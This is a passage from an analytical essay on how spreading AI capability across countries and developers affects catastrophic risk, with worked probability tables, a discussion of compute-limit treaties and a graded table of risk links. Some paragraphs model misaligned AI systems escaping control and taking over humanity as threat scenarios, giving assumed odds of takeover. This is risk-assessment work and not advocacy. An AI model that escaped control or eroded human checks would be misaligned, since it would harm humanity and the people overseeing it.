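Geography matters even to people who think every frontier developer is equally dangerous, as the proposed treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute and Soares leads it. They expect any superintelligence built with current methods to be fatal, so their only remaining remedy is to stop everyone from building one, which depends on where the chips are.

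Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect organizations much smaller than the largest companies. Inspectors could enforce the limit because a few factories make the chips and frontier training needs thousands of them. The longer governments wait, the more likely it is that hardware will spread too widely to monitor.

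A change in distribution could therefore leave this year's risk unchanged and still raise later risk by removing a future option. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will one day want to halt development, and that a halt would then cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 10%. If the spread of chips makes a halt impossible, it raises the expected risk by 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points, all of which would be left out of an assessment that covered only the direct effects of spread.

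Rivalry also makes it harder to pass domestic laws, though this may depend more on fear than on the actual gap between the United States and China. Qian cites electricity as one example of an exaggerated Chinese advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry accounts for almost two-thirds of its consumption, and cheap power cannot replace missing chips. Correcting such mistaken beliefs might do more to make regulation possible than a longer American lead would.

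Geographic rivalry is a serious obstacle to long pauses in AI development, but a weak reason to omit precautions that cause little delay. Astral Codex Ten considers the effect of safety rules on the race with China so small that "even the sign is uncertain", whereas a pause of a year or more could use up the whole US lead.

### Testing the ranking with numbers

We can use the earlier example, in which developers' failures have a common cause, to test whether the spread of AI capability matters less than the difficulty of alignment. Each developer in that example loses control with probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.02 if it is not. In the table, we vary both the chance that alignment is hard and the probability of failure if it is.

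| Chance that alignment is hard | Failure probability if it is hard | Risk with one developer | Risk with five | Added by spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 10% | 19% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 41% | 55% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 72% | 91% | 19 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 5% | 17% | 12 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 16% | 46% | 30 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 27% | 76% | 49 |

With a failure probability of 0.8, the difficulty of alignment affects the risk much more than the number of developers does. For a lone developer, raising the chance that alignment is hard from 10% to 90% raises the risk by 62 percentage points, from about 10% to 72%. Going from one developer to five raises the risk by 14 points when there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard.

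The ranking reverses when the failure probability is 0.3. Raising the chance that alignment is hard from 10% to 90% then adds 22 points for a lone developer, while going from one developer to five adds 30. The two factors also reinforce each other, since raising the chance that alignment is hard by the same amount adds 59 points when there are five developers.

If each developer fails with probability *p* and alignment's difficulty is already settled, going from one developer to *n* adds

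(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The added risk is the chance that a lone developer would succeed minus the chance that all *n* would. If each developer's chance of failure, *p*, is close to 1, the lone developer almost certainly fails, so spread can add little risk. It also adds little when *p* is close to 0, because all *n* developers probably succeed. For five developers, the added risk peaks at about 53 percentage points when *p* is about 33%. It is 20 points when *p* is 80% and 8 when *p* is 2%. Spread therefore matters most when each developer has a moderate chance of failure.

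This result makes Lawfare's second question, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, unexpectedly important. Suppose each system that escapes control has an independent three-in-eight chance of taking over. A developer's chance of causing a takeover in the hard case then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, close to the point where spread matters most. But if people can defeat either every misaligned AI or none, uncertainty about which is true lowers all the totals by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged.

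Shared methods would reduce the effect of spread further. The table assumes that, for a given difficulty of alignment, developers fail independently. If five developers used the same training methods and safety tests, their combined risk might be only that of two independent developers. With a failure probability of 0.3 and a 50% chance that alignment is hard, the risk would be 27% rather than 46%, and spread would add 11 percentage points instead of 30.

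The ranking also depends on how far each factor is varied. Moving the chance that alignment is hard from 10% to 90% covers almost the whole span of expert disagreement, while the change from one developer to five has already happened. If that chance rises only from 45% to 55%, the risk for a lone developer rises by 8 points even with a failure probability of 0.8, which is less than the 14 points added by the spread to five developers. Governments can fund research that lowers the chance of failure or adopt policies that change the number of developers, but they can't choose how hard alignment is. They should therefore compare what the same money and political effort would achieve through the research and through the policies.

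Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any numbers on these risks. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. Their objection rules out using the table to estimate the actual risk, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that the ranking depends on how likely each developer is to fail. People who call geography secondary often leave that dependence unstated.

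### Counting each effect once

Adding up separate estimates for racing, the number of developers and loss of control can count the same harm several times. A hurried developer is more likely to lose control of its system, so the harm from hurrying already appears in the estimate for loss of control. In the following example, failures are again independent, and each careful developer has a 5% chance of failure while each hurried one has a 10% chance.

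| | Careful developers | Hurried developers |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 5% | 10% |
| Five developers | 23% | 41% |

Going from one careful developer to five hurried ones raises the risk by 36 percentage points. From that final level, removing the hurry alone would lower the risk by 18 points, and removing the extra developers alone would lower it by 31. These reductions add up to 49 points, more than the whole increase. Starting instead from one careful developer and adding the two separate effects gives only 23 points, because this total leaves out the extra harm that hurrying does when there are more developers.

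One solution is to change one factor at a time in a fixed order. Adding four careful developers raises the risk by 18 points, and making all five hurry raises it by another 18, which gives the correct total of 36. Each factor's share depends on the order, so a fairer method averages the results from both orders. This attributes about 24 points to the number of developers and 12 to the hurry.

Racing and pacing need the same care because both depend on the size of the lead. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation. An assessor who credits a longer lead once for reducing racing and again for allowing more time for safety counts the same extra tests twice.

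The final outcomes can overlap too. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) points out that ordinary probability requires events that do not overlap and that somebody can describe. A faction might use AI to seize power and later lose control of its own systems, which would be both a coup and an AI takeover. If a coup has a 4% chance, a takeover has a 5% chance, and both together have a 1% chance, then the chance of at least one is 8%, not the 9% given by adding the first two. The simplest rule is to classify each scenario by how it ends, so a coup that leads to a takeover counts only as a takeover.

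Carpenter and colleagues also divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. A list of links can cover only the first two groups. An assessor should allow for the third group instead of assuming that the listed risks add up to the total.

### Grading the links

The table shows the effect of spreading capability to more countries or developers. The last column gives the other link most likely to count the same harm. "Moderate" evidence means real cases or controlled tests show that distribution changes somebody's behaviour or abilities, but nobody has shown that the change makes a catastrophe more or less likely. "Weak" evidence means the link rests mainly on formal models, historical analogies or argument. No link has strong evidence for both the change in behaviour or abilities and its effect on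 the likelihood of a catastrophe.

| Link | Effect of spread on risk | Evidence | Factor it works through | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Usually raises it, if rivals become closer | Moderate for domestic rivals, weak for foreign ones | Safety effort | Pacing |
| Pacing | Raises it, if the leader would have used a longer lead to slow down | Weak | Time for safety work | Racing |
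| Misuse | Raises it | Moderate for cyber attacks, weak for biological ones | Release policy, security and society's defences | Unequal defence |
| More chances to lose control | Raises it, most when each developer's failure is neither near certain nor negligible | Weak | Number of developers and how far they share methods | Racing |
| Weaker oversight | Disputed, since it depends on which country gains capability | Weak | Standards of the least careful developer | More chances to lose control |
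| Gradual loss of control | Raises it, if competition removes human checks | Weak | Cost of human checks and reach of common rules | Racing |
| Preventive war or sabotage | Either, since spread can narrow a gap or create a sudden shift | Weak | Expected changes in power | Domination by one state |
| War by mistake | Either, since accidents increase but blame becomes less automatic | Weak | Ability to identify an attacker | More chances to lose control |
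| Seizure of power | Lowers it, mainly through independent developers in the same country | Weak | Number of people able to refuse or expose a plot | Domination by one state |
| Domination by one state | Lowers it | Weak | Other countries' ability to resist | Seizure of power |
| Unequal defence | Lowers it, if defenders can use the capability | Moderate for unequal access, weak for catastrophic harm | Access to defensive tools and skills | Misuse |
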